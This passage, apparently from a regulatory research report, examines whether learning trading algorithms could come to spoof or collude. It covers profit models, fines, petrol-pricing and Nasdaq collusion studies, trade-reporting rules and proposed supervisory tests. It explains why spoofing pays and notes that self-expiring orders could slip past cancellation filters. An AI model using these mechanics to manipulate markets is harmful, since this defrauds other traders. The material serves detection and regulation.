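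Wang (2015), not one of the two Wangs cited above, found that spoofers on Taiwan's futures exchange preferred contracts with high volume, volatility and prices, and that spoofing widened the spread. In García Arenas's model, a wider spread makes manipulation attractive to more market makers, so one spoofer could improve conditions for the next. But he also cites a study of Canadian shares that found no strong sign of wider spreads.

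The Korean study is better evidence of profit than any of the models, because the spoofers faced real traders who could have ignored them. It doesn't show that learning algorithms would do equally well. Traders may have become harder to fool since then. Researchers also study spoofing in the markets where it happened, which are probably the ones where it was profitable. Overall, spoofing is probably profitable before penalties in some real order books, but unlikely to be in all of them.

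### Subtracting the costs

Exchange fees can favour a spoofer. Cartea and colleagues use Nasdaq data from October 2017 to model an investor who must sell 30 shares of Intel within five minutes. They assume she pays a fee of 0.3 cents per share when she sells immediately and receives a rebate of 0.2 cents per share when someone trades with an order she posted. False bids attract buyers to her posted offers, so she pays the fee less often and collects the rebate more often.

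Unlike García Arenas's market maker, this investor has spoofing as an explicit option. The researchers set an expected fine for each second she spoofs and calculate her best strategy.

| Average result | No spoofing, or a fine of 4 cents a second | Fine of 2.7 cents a second | No fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sold through posted offers | 5.9 | 15.7 | 24.3 |
| Shares sold immediately | 24.1 | 18.8 | 15.3 |
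| Shares bought through false bids | 0 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| Gain over honest selling, before the fine | 0 | $7.07 | $12.13 |

A gain of $12.13 on 30 shares is about 40 cents a share, or about 40 times the stock's one-cent spread. By a rough calculation from these averages, better execution and rebates account for only about 27 cents of the total gain. The rest comes from the assumption that the price keeps drifting upwards for as long as the false bids stand. In the case with no fine, which the researchers call extreme, the simulated price ends the five minutes about 52 cents higher than it otherwise would. If traders stopped reacting after the first few seconds, most of the profit would disappear.

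Rivals can trade against a false bid as well as ignore it. Suppose a spoofer bids for 500 shares at $99.99 so that she can sell 100 shares for two cents more each, a gain of $2. If a rival recognises the bid as false and sells her all 500 shares, and the price then falls to $99.95, she loses $20. She loses money overall if this happens more than once in 11 attempts. Byrd's unguided learner occasionally suffered heavy losses, apparently for this reason.

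The size of the orders needed also increases the spoofer's risk. Cartea and colleagues estimate that turning Intel's book from sell-heavy to buy-heavy would have taken bids for about 10,154 shares, roughly 30 times the average bid. If all those bids were filled, each one-cent fall in the price would cost the spoofer just over $100. A firm's limits on order size or stock holdings could block such orders before they reached the exchange, even if the algorithm had learned to place them. Surveillance staff would also find them easier to spot than small orders, although a filter that searches for cancellation messages could miss orders set to expire automatically.

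In stocks with short queues, the same tilt takes fewer shares and attracts less attention. Tilting Amazon's book by that much required bids for only about 420 shares, calculated by the same method. Risk limits and surveillance therefore probably stop false orders at the best price less often in these stocks, where a spoofer can work with small orders.

### A fine that arrives years later

In the model of Cartea and colleagues, a fine of four cents a second stops the spoofing completely. Over five minutes the fine comes to $12, almost exactly what the investor could gain. This fits deterrence theory, in which an offender stops once the expected penalty cancels the benefit.

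The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the investor sold 9,000 shares instead of 30, in lots of 300, the expected penalty needed to deter manipulation would be about $3,600 for a five-minute sale. If regulators caught one such sale in a thousand, the fine for that sale would have to be about $3.6 million.

This works for an investor who includes the fine in her calculations. A learning algorithm responds only to what enters its reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 and half-second steps, a loss of $1 million one minute from now counts for about $2,100, and the same loss five minutes from now counts for far less than a cent. A fine that arrives years later would have no effect on the algorithm's behavior, even if its reward included the fine. In practice the reward wouldn't include it, because the firm pays the fine from its bank account, perhaps long after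 it has replaced the algorithm.

So the fine can only change the algorithm's behaviour by influencing the people at the firm. If they expect to pay it, they can penalise suspicious behaviour during training (as Byrd did), remove actions the algorithm could misuse, or make it more averse to holding stock. But where liability for spoofing depends on intent, they have little incentive to do any of this.

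An exchange could directly influence what the algorithm learns by charging for every message, because the charge would immediately reduce its reward. In the small order book at the start, the spoofer made $2 with six messages: she posted and withdrew two large orders and placed two real ones. A charge of 34 cents per message would turn her profit into a loss. But an honest market maker also earns $2 for buying and selling 100 shares in that book. If she adjusted both her quotes ten times before they traded, she would pay $6.80, so a charge high enough to stop the spoofer would probably drive out the market maker first.

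## How field data were used on two similar questions

Profit calculations can show that an order book rewards manipulation, but not that anyone's software has learned to manipulate it. Economists have twice tried to answer a similar question from market data. One group asked whether pricing software had weakened competition between German petrol stations, although no public record showed which stations used it. Another asked why share dealers on Nasdaq in the 1990s almost never quoted certain prices. Both cases are about collusion rather than manipulation, but like anyone who studies trading algorithms, the economists could see what firms did and not why they did it.

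### Petrol stations that changed how they set prices

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the prices on to websites and apps for drivers. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these prices to study pricing software that, according to trade publications, became widely available in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article on the study with the same main title, write that the software's developers reveal little about how it works. The developers do say that it uses machine learning, takes in rivals' prices and the station's own sales and costs, and mostly runs without human intervention.

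The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in behaviour. Suppose a station changes its price about five times a day for a year and a half, and then about nine times a day. A structural-break test fits this record twice, once with a single average and once with separate averages before and after a particular week, and measures how much better the second fit is. The test is repeated for every week, and the week with the largest improvement is the best candidate for when the behaviour changed. The researchers ran this test on several behaviours that pricing software ought to affect. They counted a station as an adopter if the best candidates for at least two behaviours fell within four weeks of each other.

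The list of behaviours changed as they revised the study, and so did the results.

| | January 2021 version | Version accepted by the journal in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours tested | Number of price changes a day, their average size, speed of response to rivals | Number of price changes a day, speed of response to rivals, response to crude oil prices, response to local weather |
| Stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
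| Rise in margins after adoption | About 9% | About 15% |
| Rise in margins where every local station adopted | About 38% (markets with two stations) | Almost 40% (markets with two or three) |

Every record has a best candidate week, even if nothing changed, so some matches will occur by chance unless the researchers discard weak breaks. If three candidate weeks fell at random in a 100-week period, two would be within four weeks of each other about a quarter of the time. But chance matches would be spread over the whole period, and most of the matches came in mid-2017, when the software reached the market. The method is therefore probably more reliable for the adopters as a group than for any one station.

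Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, which makes its effect hard to isolate. An ambitious new manager might buy it and raise prices in the same month, and the increase would be wrongly attributed to the software. Economists deal with this by using an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection with the station's prices. The researchers used the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology or train people to use it, whatever is happening at a particular station. As a check, they tried the quality of local broadband, which most such software needs, and got similar but somewhat larger estimates. The brand instrument would fail if headquarters changed something else at the same time, for example by telling stations to stop undercutting their neighbours.

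### Where margins rose, and when

The most informative part of the study compares stations with and without local rivals. In Assad and colleagues' 2021 version, adopters with rivals in their postcode raised their margins (the gap between the retail and wholesale price) by 0.9 cents a litre, while adopters without rivals showed no statistically significant change. If the software were only better at predicting demand or following wholesale prices, it should have helped both groups.

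In postcodes with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one station adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre if both did. That adds €1.60 to a station's earnings on a 50-litre tank.

Margins didn't begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The researchers took the delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning, since those in Calvano and colleagues' simulations also needed a long time to settle. At about the same time as margins rose, the stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A faster response to both would prove little, because stations were identified as adopters partly by how fast they responded. The difference between cuts and rises is better evidence because the definition of an adopter doesn't require it.

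The immediate matching that looks like punishment could be a fixed rule that a programmer wrote into the software. A station that knows its rival will match any cut has no reason to cut, even if neither algorithm has learned anything. The 2021 version cites a model by Brown and MacKay in which prices can rise without collusion when firms compete through algorithms. A fixed rule should raise margins quickly, so the delay counts against this explanation, but station managers may have taken a year to trust the software and stop overriding it. Clark and Ershov don't mention the delay in their 2023 summary, which relies on the comparisons between markets and the response to price cuts.

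The study also doesn't establish which algorithm each station used. Clark and Ershov acknowledge this and recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software. If neighbouring stations bought the same program, its supplier might be coordinating them with data from both, but that explanation would be much less likely if they bought different programs. Harrington (2024) writes that software from one developer, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany, which makes a common supplier plausible but doesn't show that any two neighbours shared it. The 2021 review *Algorithmic collusion* made the same point about an early version of the study and rated it as only "weak positive" evidence.

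The direction of the result has stayed the same through several revisions, but its size has changed. Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper put the rise in two-station markets at 28%. The study is still a standard reference in research on algorithmic collusion, including *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026). Other researchers can also get historical German price data. For example, *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* (2026) cites files of price changes at individual stations. But files like these don't show which stations use pricing software, so anyone who repeats the study will have to infer adoption again.

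The study is good evidence that competition fell between stations that adopted the software in a live market, and the software is the most likely cause. It is weaker evidence that the software learned to collude.

### Dealers who avoided odd eighths

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq was a dealer market, in which competing dealers posted bids and asks under their own names. They quoted most shares in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Small customers usually bought at the best ask and sold at the best bid.

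In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every quote is a multiple of 25 cents, the spread can't be narrower than 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and then sold them therefore paid at least $250, when a spread of an eighth would have cost $125. Christie and Schultz could not reject the hypothesis that the dealers were implicitly colluding.

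Newspapers reported this on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that on 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly quoted many more odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly half. The same happened in Apple on the next trading day. Individual dealers' quotes in Apple and Microsoft showed that the dealers had moved in unison.

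The cost of dealing in Microsoft shares is unlikely to have halved overnight, so it's hard to believe that cost alone had kept the spread wide. But the newspaper coverage may not have been the only cause of the change. Market makers had met officials of the National Association of Securities Dealers, which oversaw Nasdaq, at Bear Stearns's offices on 24 May. According to the SEC's *Report Pursuant to Section 21(a)* on Nasdaq (1996), some of the market makers tried to narrow spreads in prominent shares after that meeting.

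Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied 67 other shares whose dealers began to use odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. Dealers often switched within a day, and spreads changed sharply when they did.

### Innocent explanations

Lawrence Harris proposed in 1991 that traders sometimes settle on round prices because a shorter list of possible prices makes negotiation quicker. Christie and Schultz found that this didn't explain the missing quotes, and neither did the amount of trading or the other usual influences on spreads.

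Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, offered a different explanation based on preference trading, in which brokers often sent orders to a particular dealer, who filled them at the best quoted price even if another dealer was quoting it. A dealer who improved the best price would then lower every dealer's earnings, including its own, without winning much extra business. Godek argued that, under these conditions, each share's economic characteristics explained which fractions its dealers used. If so, the pattern could arise without any understanding between dealers.

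*Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes* (Barclay, 1997) followed 472 shares that left Nasdaq for the New York or American exchange, to test whether high trading costs explained the wide spreads. If so, the spreads should have stayed wide after the move. They fell immediately for the shares whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not for the others. Barclay disclosed that he was a consultant to the plaintiffs suing the dealers. His result doesn't fully exclude Godek's explanation, because leaving Nasdaq might also have ended preference trading in those shares.

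### What the investigators could see and hear

American authorities had powers that the economists lacked. For *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), the Department of Justice's civil price-fixing case against 24 firms, investigators took more than 225 depositions and listened to about 4,500 hours of phone calls that dealers had recorded in the ordinary course of business.

Data on each dealer's own quotes, which Christie and Schultz did not have, revealed a convention among dealers. A dealer whose bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart could quote only in even eighths. To use odd eighths, it had to narrow that gap, which exposed it to more unwanted trades. According to the SEC, before May 1994 dealers followed this convention in more than 90% of domestic Nasdaq stocks priced above $10.

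The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same shares on Instinet, an anonymous trading system for brokers and large investors. That undermines the idea that they simply found round prices convenient. The SEC thought anonymity was part of the reason for the difference, but a more important reason was that Instinet prices did not affect what dealers' ordinary customers paid. New rules began to include prices from systems like Instinet in Nasdaq's best bid and offer in January 1997. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) still found that dealers quoted odd fractions more often when they could do so anonymously, which suggests that fear of other dealers' reactions also mattered.

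Traders testified that if a dealer broke the convention, others would phone to complain and sometimes refuse to trade with it. One trader explained that such calls had worked on him when he was junior because "I wanted to be accepted". Others said that senior colleagues had taught them the convention as a matter of professional ethics.

The recordings also exposed coordination that the quotes alone did not show. On 17 June 1994, a market maker in AES Corporation was bidding $18.25 a share, 25 cents more than anyone else. A second market maker, which was buying shares from a customer, phoned to ask for a lower bid so that it could pay less. The first dropped its bid to $18, and the second bought 8,000 shares at that price, which cost the customer $2,000. The second then sold 6,500 shares to the first at $18.25. The lower bid looked routine in the public quotes, but the recording showed that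 the two market makers had arranged it to give the customer a false picture of demand.

Even with this evidence, the Justice Department found no sign that the dealers had expressly agreed on the convention, and no witness could say how it began. The department still argued that the convention had become an illegal agreement. It called the parallel quotes "some--but not conclusive--evidence" and also relied on the phone calls, the refusals to trade, the Instinet quotes and the change after the publicity. The firms settled without admitting anything. The settlement required them to record and review samples of their traders' calls, and it barred any finding of a violation based on parallel conduct alone.

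The collusion that had looked tacit in the price data turned out to involve a good deal of communication. The same odd eighths would have been missing if every dealer had learned, without talking to the others, that undercutting was unprofitable.

### Why trading algorithms are harder to study

Public prices showed a suspicious pattern in both cases, but explaining it took other information. The petrol researchers needed adoption dates, even inferred ones, to link higher margins to software. The Nasdaq investigators needed testimony, recordings and dealer-level quotes. Trading algorithms have no phone calls to record, so the closest equivalent would be a firm's internal records of what it rewarded its algorithm for and how the algorithm's behaviour changed.

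Inferring adoption from behaviour also requires knowing whose behaviour it is. Petrol stations can be identified by address and brand, and the dealers on Nasdaq quoted under their own names. Public order-book data usually lack such names, so a researcher who sees traders in a share start cancelling orders faster in March can't tell whether one firm changed its software, a new firm arrived, or a slow one left. Without a continuous record for each trader, the researcher can't run the break test.

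Even a record that names the firm might not be enough if the firm updates its software every week or runs several algorithms at once. The petrol method looks for one lasting change and then follows the station for more than a year. In that time, a trading firm and its rivals may have replaced their algorithms many times. The firm's behaviour may also change abruptly because of news, new fees or a change in volatility. Separate comparison markets are harder to find too. A petrol station in one town can adopt an algorithm while a station in another doesn't, but a large trading firm can introduce the same algorithm in thousands of shares on the same morning.

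Petrol researchers can subtract the wholesale price from the retail price and get a reasonable measure of profit. A market maker's costs include the risk of holding stock and the losses from trading with people who know more, and neither has a published price. If two market makers widen their spread from two cents to six, they may be colluding, or they may both expect news. The long argument over Nasdaq spreads was largely about this problem, although researchers there could see a pattern of missing prices without estimating costs. Spoofing leaves only cancelled orders like those of honest market makers, with no similar gap in prices. To measure the harm, a researcher would have to estimate what the price would have been without those orders.

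## What market records show today and what they leave out

Academics have almost no data on which traders rely on which algorithms, which is partly why Goldstein studies trading algorithms in simulations. Supervisors know more, at least in the European Union, where trading firms have had to give each algorithm a code and include it in their reports since January 2018. A supervisor there can use the code to tell which of a firm's algorithms made a trade, but not whether that algorithm follows fixed rules or learns.

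### Codes for algorithms in European trade reports

An investment firm that trades a share in the EU must report the transaction to its national supervisor by the end of the next working day. Field 57 of the report identifies the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell. Britain kept the rule for this field after leaving the EU, and the text is in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. If an algorithm made the decision, the firm must give it a code that is unique to each "set of code or trading strategy", whatever markets the algorithm trades in, and can't later reuse that code for a different algorithm. Field 59, described in Better Regulation's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*, identifies the person or algorithm that chose the venue or other conditions of execution.

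Suppose one algorithm decides to buy 10,000 shares and another splits the order among three exchanges. The firm's reports of the resulting trades all contain the same two codes, so a supervisor can find every trade the pair made.

The codes have three weaknesses for anyone looking for learned manipulation. The first is that each firm creates its own. Two banks that license the same program will report different codes, so a supervisor can't use the codes to check whether rivals share a supplier. Firms also disagree about what counts as one strategy. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) warns that some may group many instruments and venues into one strategy while others claim to have thousands.

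The codes also miss some traders. A firm fills in field 57 only when it trades for itself or manages a client's money at its own discretion. If a hedge fund's algorithm decides to buy and a broker carries out the order, the broker's report doesn't identify the fund's algorithm.

The third weakness is specific to systems that learn. In the Q-learning example near the start of this report, five small updates made the system start spoofing without changing its program code. Its trading strategy had arguably changed, but a firm that assigns identifying codes by program would have no reason to issue a new one. The supervisor would then see a single algorithm whose behaviour changed for no visible reason.

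### Orders that never traded

Transaction reports cover only completed trades. They would show that the spoofer in the small order book bought and sold 100 shares, but would omit her two false orders. The reports are more useful for trade-based manipulation, because every order that moved the price led to a real trade.

The false orders are in a second set of EU records, which exchanges and other trading venues must keep for five years. These records cover every new order, change and cancellation, along with the member that sent it and codes for the people or algorithms responsible for it. Supervisors can ask for the records, but each venue keeps its own file. If an algorithm posts false bids on one exchange and sells on another, a supervisor has to combine two files to see the whole scheme. High-frequency trading firms must also keep their own record of every order they send.

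Neither set of records is about to disappear, although the EU is redesigning its reporting system. ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) left both rulebooks unchanged and called for a broader review. That review produced ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), which recommends that firms eventually "report once" under a single framework instead of sending overlapping reports under three. ESMA has not yet decided which fields the new templates will contain. In the meantime, it plans to stop pressing firms to report a few optional fields, such as the one that marks short sales. The algorithm codes are not among those fields.

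One of the interim measures could leave more errors in the data used for long studies. By default, firms would have to correct reports from only the past three years instead of five, though supervisors could demand the full five in serious cases. A firm that discovered it had used the wrong algorithm code four years ago would normally not have to correct it. Firms would still have to keep their own records for five years.

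### Germany, the United States, India and public ledgers

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 made it the first EU country to require exchange members to mark orders generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm. EU law has since extended similar marking to exchanges in every member state. Knowing only that an order is algorithmic now reveals very little, because the EU's definition includes any trade in which a computer sets the price, quantity or timing, even if a person approves it. ESMA calls professional trading without algorithms an exception.

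The United States has better records of orders but worse records of algorithms. The Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC ordered in 2012, follows each order in American shares and listed options from the broker who received it to its execution or cancellation, across all exchanges. Brokers identify customers by code, and since 2025 the SEC has not required the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. With these records, investigators can link a false bid on one exchange to a sale on another. They can't do this if either order was for a futures contract, because the audit trail leaves out futures. Brokers also don't have to report which algorithm chose an order, so a customer who runs ten algorithms appears in the records as a single trader.

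India comes closest to classifying algorithms. Under rules that its securities regulator, SEBI, issued in February 2025 for retail investors' algorithmic trading, exchanges approve algorithms and brokers tag each algorithm's orders with an identifier. The rules distinguish "white box" algorithms, whose logic the user can see and reproduce, from "black box" algorithms, whose logic is hidden. A simple fixed rule is a black box if its seller keeps it secret, so the labels don't separate fixed systems from learning ones. The provider of a black-box algorithm must register it again if its logic changes, which is more than the European codes clearly require. However, this requirement is poorly suited to an algorithm that changes a little after every trade.

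Public blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, are the only major source of market records that anyone can read. They record transactions by wallet, so a researcher can follow one wallet for years, but a trader can open any number of wallets. Many crypto and prediction markets also match orders on private servers and write only the completed trades to the ledger, so cancelled orders never appear there. A few exchanges, such as Hyperliquid, put the order book itself on a blockchain, which makes cancelled orders visible.

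Even a complete ledger doesn't identify the software trading from each wallet. During the rush into the token FEET, an outsider could have seen many wallets buying it, but only the developers' records showed that they all used the same language model.

| Record | Who can see it | Includes cancelled orders? | Links one trader across venues? | Separates fixed rules from learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
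| EU transaction reports | Supervisors | No | Yes | No |
| EU venues' order records | The venue, and supervisors on request | Yes | Only if a supervisor combines the files | No |
| German order marking | Exchanges and supervisors | Yes | Only if a supervisor combines the files | No |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | The SEC, exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, FINRA | Yes | Yes, but not in futures | No |
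| Indian algorithm tags | Brokers, exchanges and SEBI | Yes | Only if SEBI combines the files | No, only visible from hidden logic |
| Public ledgers | Anyone | Only where the order book is on the ledger | By wallet, and a trader may have many | No |

Academics can use the confidential records only if a supervisor or exchange lets them, as the Korea Exchange did for the study of spoofing there. Goldstein's remark therefore describes two problems. Academics mostly lack access to the records, and the records available to supervisors omit the facts they would need.

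### What is missing, and what firms already keep

To tell whether an algorithm had learned to manipulate, it would help to know which version of the model was running, when the firm retrained it, what reward it was maximising, what data it saw, which other actions it considered, and when people intervened. None of the records above contains all of this information, and most contain none of it.

In April 2026, the AFM proposed minimum documentation for self-learning trading algorithms that would cover about half of this list. Firms would record model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective function (the formula for the reward) and interventions. The proposal overlaps with existing EU rules on algorithmic trading. *General Organisational Requirements*, a chapter of RTS 6, requires firms to have methods for designing, approving and keeping records of their algorithms. ESMA's February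 2026 briefing, which it describes as non-binding, explains in more detail how supervisors should apply such rules (ESMA, 2026).

| Missing information | AFM's proposed minimum | Existing duties, as ESMA explains them |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Firms must time-stamp, approve and record every material change |
| Retraining dates | Yes | Recorded if the retraining counts as a material change |
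| Reward being maximised | Changes to it | Recorded if a change to it may alter the algorithm's behaviour |
| Data the model saw | Not listed | A new data feed may count as a material change, but ESMA doesn't mention the inputs to each decision |
| Actions considered | Not listed | Not mentioned |
| Human interventions | Yes | Changes to limits and kill switches, but not every occasion when someone steps in |

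So European firms should already have some of the missing facts in their files, but these files are separate from the trading records. A supervisor who sees an algorithm start to cancel large bids in March would have to ask the firm whether it retrained the model in February. If transaction reports and order records included the model version, the supervisor could check every firm at once without asking.

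The existing duty also depends on what counts as a material change. ESMA defines it as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, and gives retraining as an example of a change after which firms should consider testing again. It adds that many small recalibrations can accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested. This happened in the Q-learning example, where the fifth and smallest update made the system start spoofing. A firm that recorded only large updates would have recorded none of the five. For an algorithm that learns while it trades, saving a copy at fixed intervals, such as every evening, would be safer than relying on staff to judge which changes matter.

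The two items missing from the AFM's list, the inputs and the actions considered, bear most directly on why an algorithm sent an order. Investigators could use them to distinguish the two hypothetical systems in the first section, whose orders were identical. Unlike a list of versions and retraining dates, a Q-learner's table would show that the bid's value came from selling at a higher price afterwards, and that buying the shares was an outcome to avoid.

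The AFM may think existing law already covers this, since it reads RTS 6 as requiring firms to be able to reconstruct trading decisions afterwards. Taken literally, that means firms would need the model's inputs as well as the model. But the AFM also says firms may struggle to explain why a complex model placed an order at a particular moment, so it seems doubtful that all of them can reconstruct their trading decisions now.

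Written explanations are a poor substitute for such data. A language model can describe its reasons for a trade, but Tran and Yu found that what their trading models wrote was an unreliable guide to what they did. The AFM also warns that language models fill gaps in regulatory reports with plausible inventions, and that their output should not serve as evidence unless someone can trace it to source data. People may be deliberately vague. An employee who switches off an algorithm for posting false bids, for example, has an obvious reason to write "unexpected behaviour" in the intervention log. Supervisors should therefore prefer logs that the system writes automatically as events happen.

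Firms have to assess their algorithmic trading every year, and in its briefing ESMA asks supervisors to check how these assessments deal with AI. Even before the law changes, supervisors could use this check to start asking firms which algorithm codes belong to systems that learn, and which of those systems keep learning while they trade.

### Objections to disclosing more

Trading firms have a legitimate interest in secrecy. A profitable strategy can stop working once rivals copy it, and a competent rival might be able to rebuild it from just the reward formula or a list of inputs. Sharing these details with a supervisor is less risky than publishing them, but supervisors' computers can be hacked and their staff sometimes leave to join trading firms. In 2015 the CFTC proposed rules that would have given it access to firms' source code without a subpoena. The industry objected strongly, and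 the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020.

This objection is much stronger against some of the six items than others. A rival would learn almost nothing from knowing that algorithm 4017 is a reinforcement learner retrained on 3 March. Firms could report such facts routinely and keep the model, its inputs and its reward formula on their own premises, where a supervisor could inspect them when there is a reason. A firm that bought its algorithm can't use the supplier's secrecy as an excuse, because ESMA expects firms to keep access to the data, tests and records of algorithms that others run for them.

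Full publication is harder to defend, for reasons beyond the firms' profits. If anyone could follow each trader's orders by a permanent code, they could easily recognise a large investor's orders, which would make order-flow exploitation much easier. Codes published in real time could also help algorithms collude. The simulated speculators of Dou and colleagues could infer a rival's actions only from past prices, and a public code would be a far better clue. Anonymity also seems to have helped competition among the Nasdaq dealers. Publishing the data months later would mostly solve the collusion problem but only partly solve the exploitation problem, since a large investor may trade in the same way for years.

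A new field for an algorithm's type would add to reporting costs, which the EU is trying to reduce. According to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*, the proposed simplification could save up to €1 billion a year. The added cost would probably be small. For derivatives and securities financing, where both sides of a deal have to report it, firms told ESMA that the main expense was matching the two reports and investigating the differences. An algorithm's type would need no matching, because only its owner would report it. The field should be a short list of options, since ESMA has found that free text is hard to compare across firms. Adding the field while ESMA is designing new templates would also be cheaper than changing them later.

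A large trading firm can easily afford to store the inputs to its algorithms' decisions, although a small firm with many algorithms might not be able to. If an algorithm stores 1,000 inputs at four bytes each for every decision, and makes 10 million decisions a day, it produces 40 gigabytes a day, or about 50 terabytes over five years of trading. The firm would not need to store the actions considered as well if it kept a copy of each model version, because it could run the model again later to recover how it ranked every action. For an algorithm that learns after every trade, the firm would also have to keep the rewards, so that it could repeat the updates between one saved copy and the next.

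## Studies that could settle the question

Researchers could ask whether a learning algorithm can come to manipulate a live market, whether one has done so and, if so, how common this is. Better records will help only if researchers know what to compare, which depends on the question they are asking. One well-documented case at a trading firm would answer the first two questions but not the third. A successful trial by researchers would prove that such manipulation can happen, but not that any firm's algorithm has done it. A statistical study might show that false orders became more common as firms adopted learning systems, but not identify any specific case.

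### Comparing markets as firms switch over

Suppose a firm replaces fixed rules with a learning system in 50 shares in March and in another 50 in September, and never does so in a third group. A supervisor counts suspicious sequences, in which the firm posts a large order on one side of the book, trades on the other side, and cancels the large order within a second. These are invented counts per 1,000 trades:

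| Shares | February | April | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched in March | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Switched in September | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Never switched | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Between February and April, the count rises by three in the shares that switched and by one in all the others. The rise of one presumably has a market-wide cause, so the estimated effect of switching is two. In the autumn, the count rises by two in the September group and not at all in the shares that never switched. A single piece of market news is unlikely to explain both extra increases, since they occur at different dates and only in shares the firm had just switched.

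The supervisor has to choose the comparison group carefully. The algorithms in the March group are still learning in the autumn, and their count also rises by two between August and October. If the supervisor compared the September group with the March group, the estimated effect would be zero.

For this study, a supervisor needs each firm's orders, the date the firm switched on the system in each share, and a description of what the system is allowed to do. An increase in suspicious order sequences after the system is switched on would support the claim that learning leads to manipulation, provided the sequences make money from other traders' reactions. If the number of suspicious sequences stays flat, that would be evidence against the claim, as long as the study is large enough to detect a modest increase.

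The main rival explanation for a rise in cancelled orders is that an honest learning system also cancels more, because it updates its quotes faster. The supervisor could test this by comparing shares in which other traders react strongly to the order book with shares in which they hardly react. Faster quoting should increase cancellations in both groups, whereas spoofing should increase them mostly in the first, where it is more profitable. Firms also choose when to switch to a learning system, as petrol stations did, so a rollout in random order would be better evidence than one the firm timed itself.

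Robinhood, an American broker for small investors, has come close to a staggered rollout. In May 2026 it let customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account. The agents could trade only shares at first, and the company expected to add derivatives, crypto and prediction markets later (CNA, *Robinhood opens platform to AI agents for trading, credit card purchases*). By 29 September, more than 150,000 customers had such accounts, and Robinhood had announced agents built into its own app (Robinhood, 2026). Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models.

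Researchers could compare each type of asset before and after the agents gain access to it. But these agents are language models trading for customers who mostly have small accounts, and an agent may only be doing what its customer asked. Researchers would probably learn more about herding, or about whether others can easily mislead the agents, than about autonomous manipulation. They may find few adopters to compare among professional firms, since the traders St. Clair interviewed thought agentic traders were still "a long way off".

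### Retraining a firm's model with one thing changed

A supervisor with access to a trading algorithm can test why it sends a particular order, which a comparison of markets can't reveal. She can change one feature of the algorithm's environment and see whether it still sends the order.

If a firm's model often posts large bids and cancels them, a supervisor could test whether it is spoofing by retraining copies of it in two versions of a market simulator. In the ordinary version, other traders see the model's orders and react to them. In the altered version, they can't see these orders but can still trade with them, as with hidden orders on some real exchanges. The hidden bids can't mislead anyone, but they can still buy shares when a seller arrives. A spoofing model should therefore learn to stop sending large bids in the altered version, while a market maker's model should keep sending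 them.

The retraining is necessary because a model that has stopped learning may keep sending useless bids indefinitely. The supervisor also needs to retrain many copies of the model because training involves chance. Suppose 15 of 20 copies still send and cancel large bids after retraining in the ordinary market, but only 2 of 20 do so in the altered one. That would mean most of the bids depended on other traders seeing them. If 14 copies still did so in the altered market, something else would explain the bids.

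However, honest orders also benefit from being seen. A visible bid can attract sellers, so an honest market maker might send fewer bids if nobody could see them. To measure this effect, the supervisor could test a hand-written market maker and a hand-written spoofer with the same change. She would also need a simulator whose traders react to the order book roughly as real traders do. If they ignore it, spoofing gains the model nothing in either version, and the test can't distinguish an honest model from one that would spoof on a real exchange.

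Researchers have tested their own algorithms in altered markets. Mizuta switched off his program's effect on prices, and Dou and colleagues hid past prices from their speculators. The AFM notes that trading firms in the EU already have to test their algorithms under different scenarios. A supervisor could ask them to add an altered market to those tests.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit for collusion that uses the algorithm's own market data instead of a simulator. The audit relies on calibrated regret, which is roughly how much more a seller would have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one.

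The same idea applies to the two speculators in the earlier example. When both hold back, each could earn 6.9 more per period by trading the competitive amount while the other still held back. A speculator that keeps passing up this gain has high regret and fails the audit. When both compete, neither can gain by changing its order, so both pass. The algorithm must sometimes try other prices so that the auditor can estimate what they would have earned, and Hartline and colleagues calculate how much data is enough. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops the test further and classes a duty to pass such an audit as a per se rule, so a seller who fails has broken it whether or not anyone can prove an agreement.

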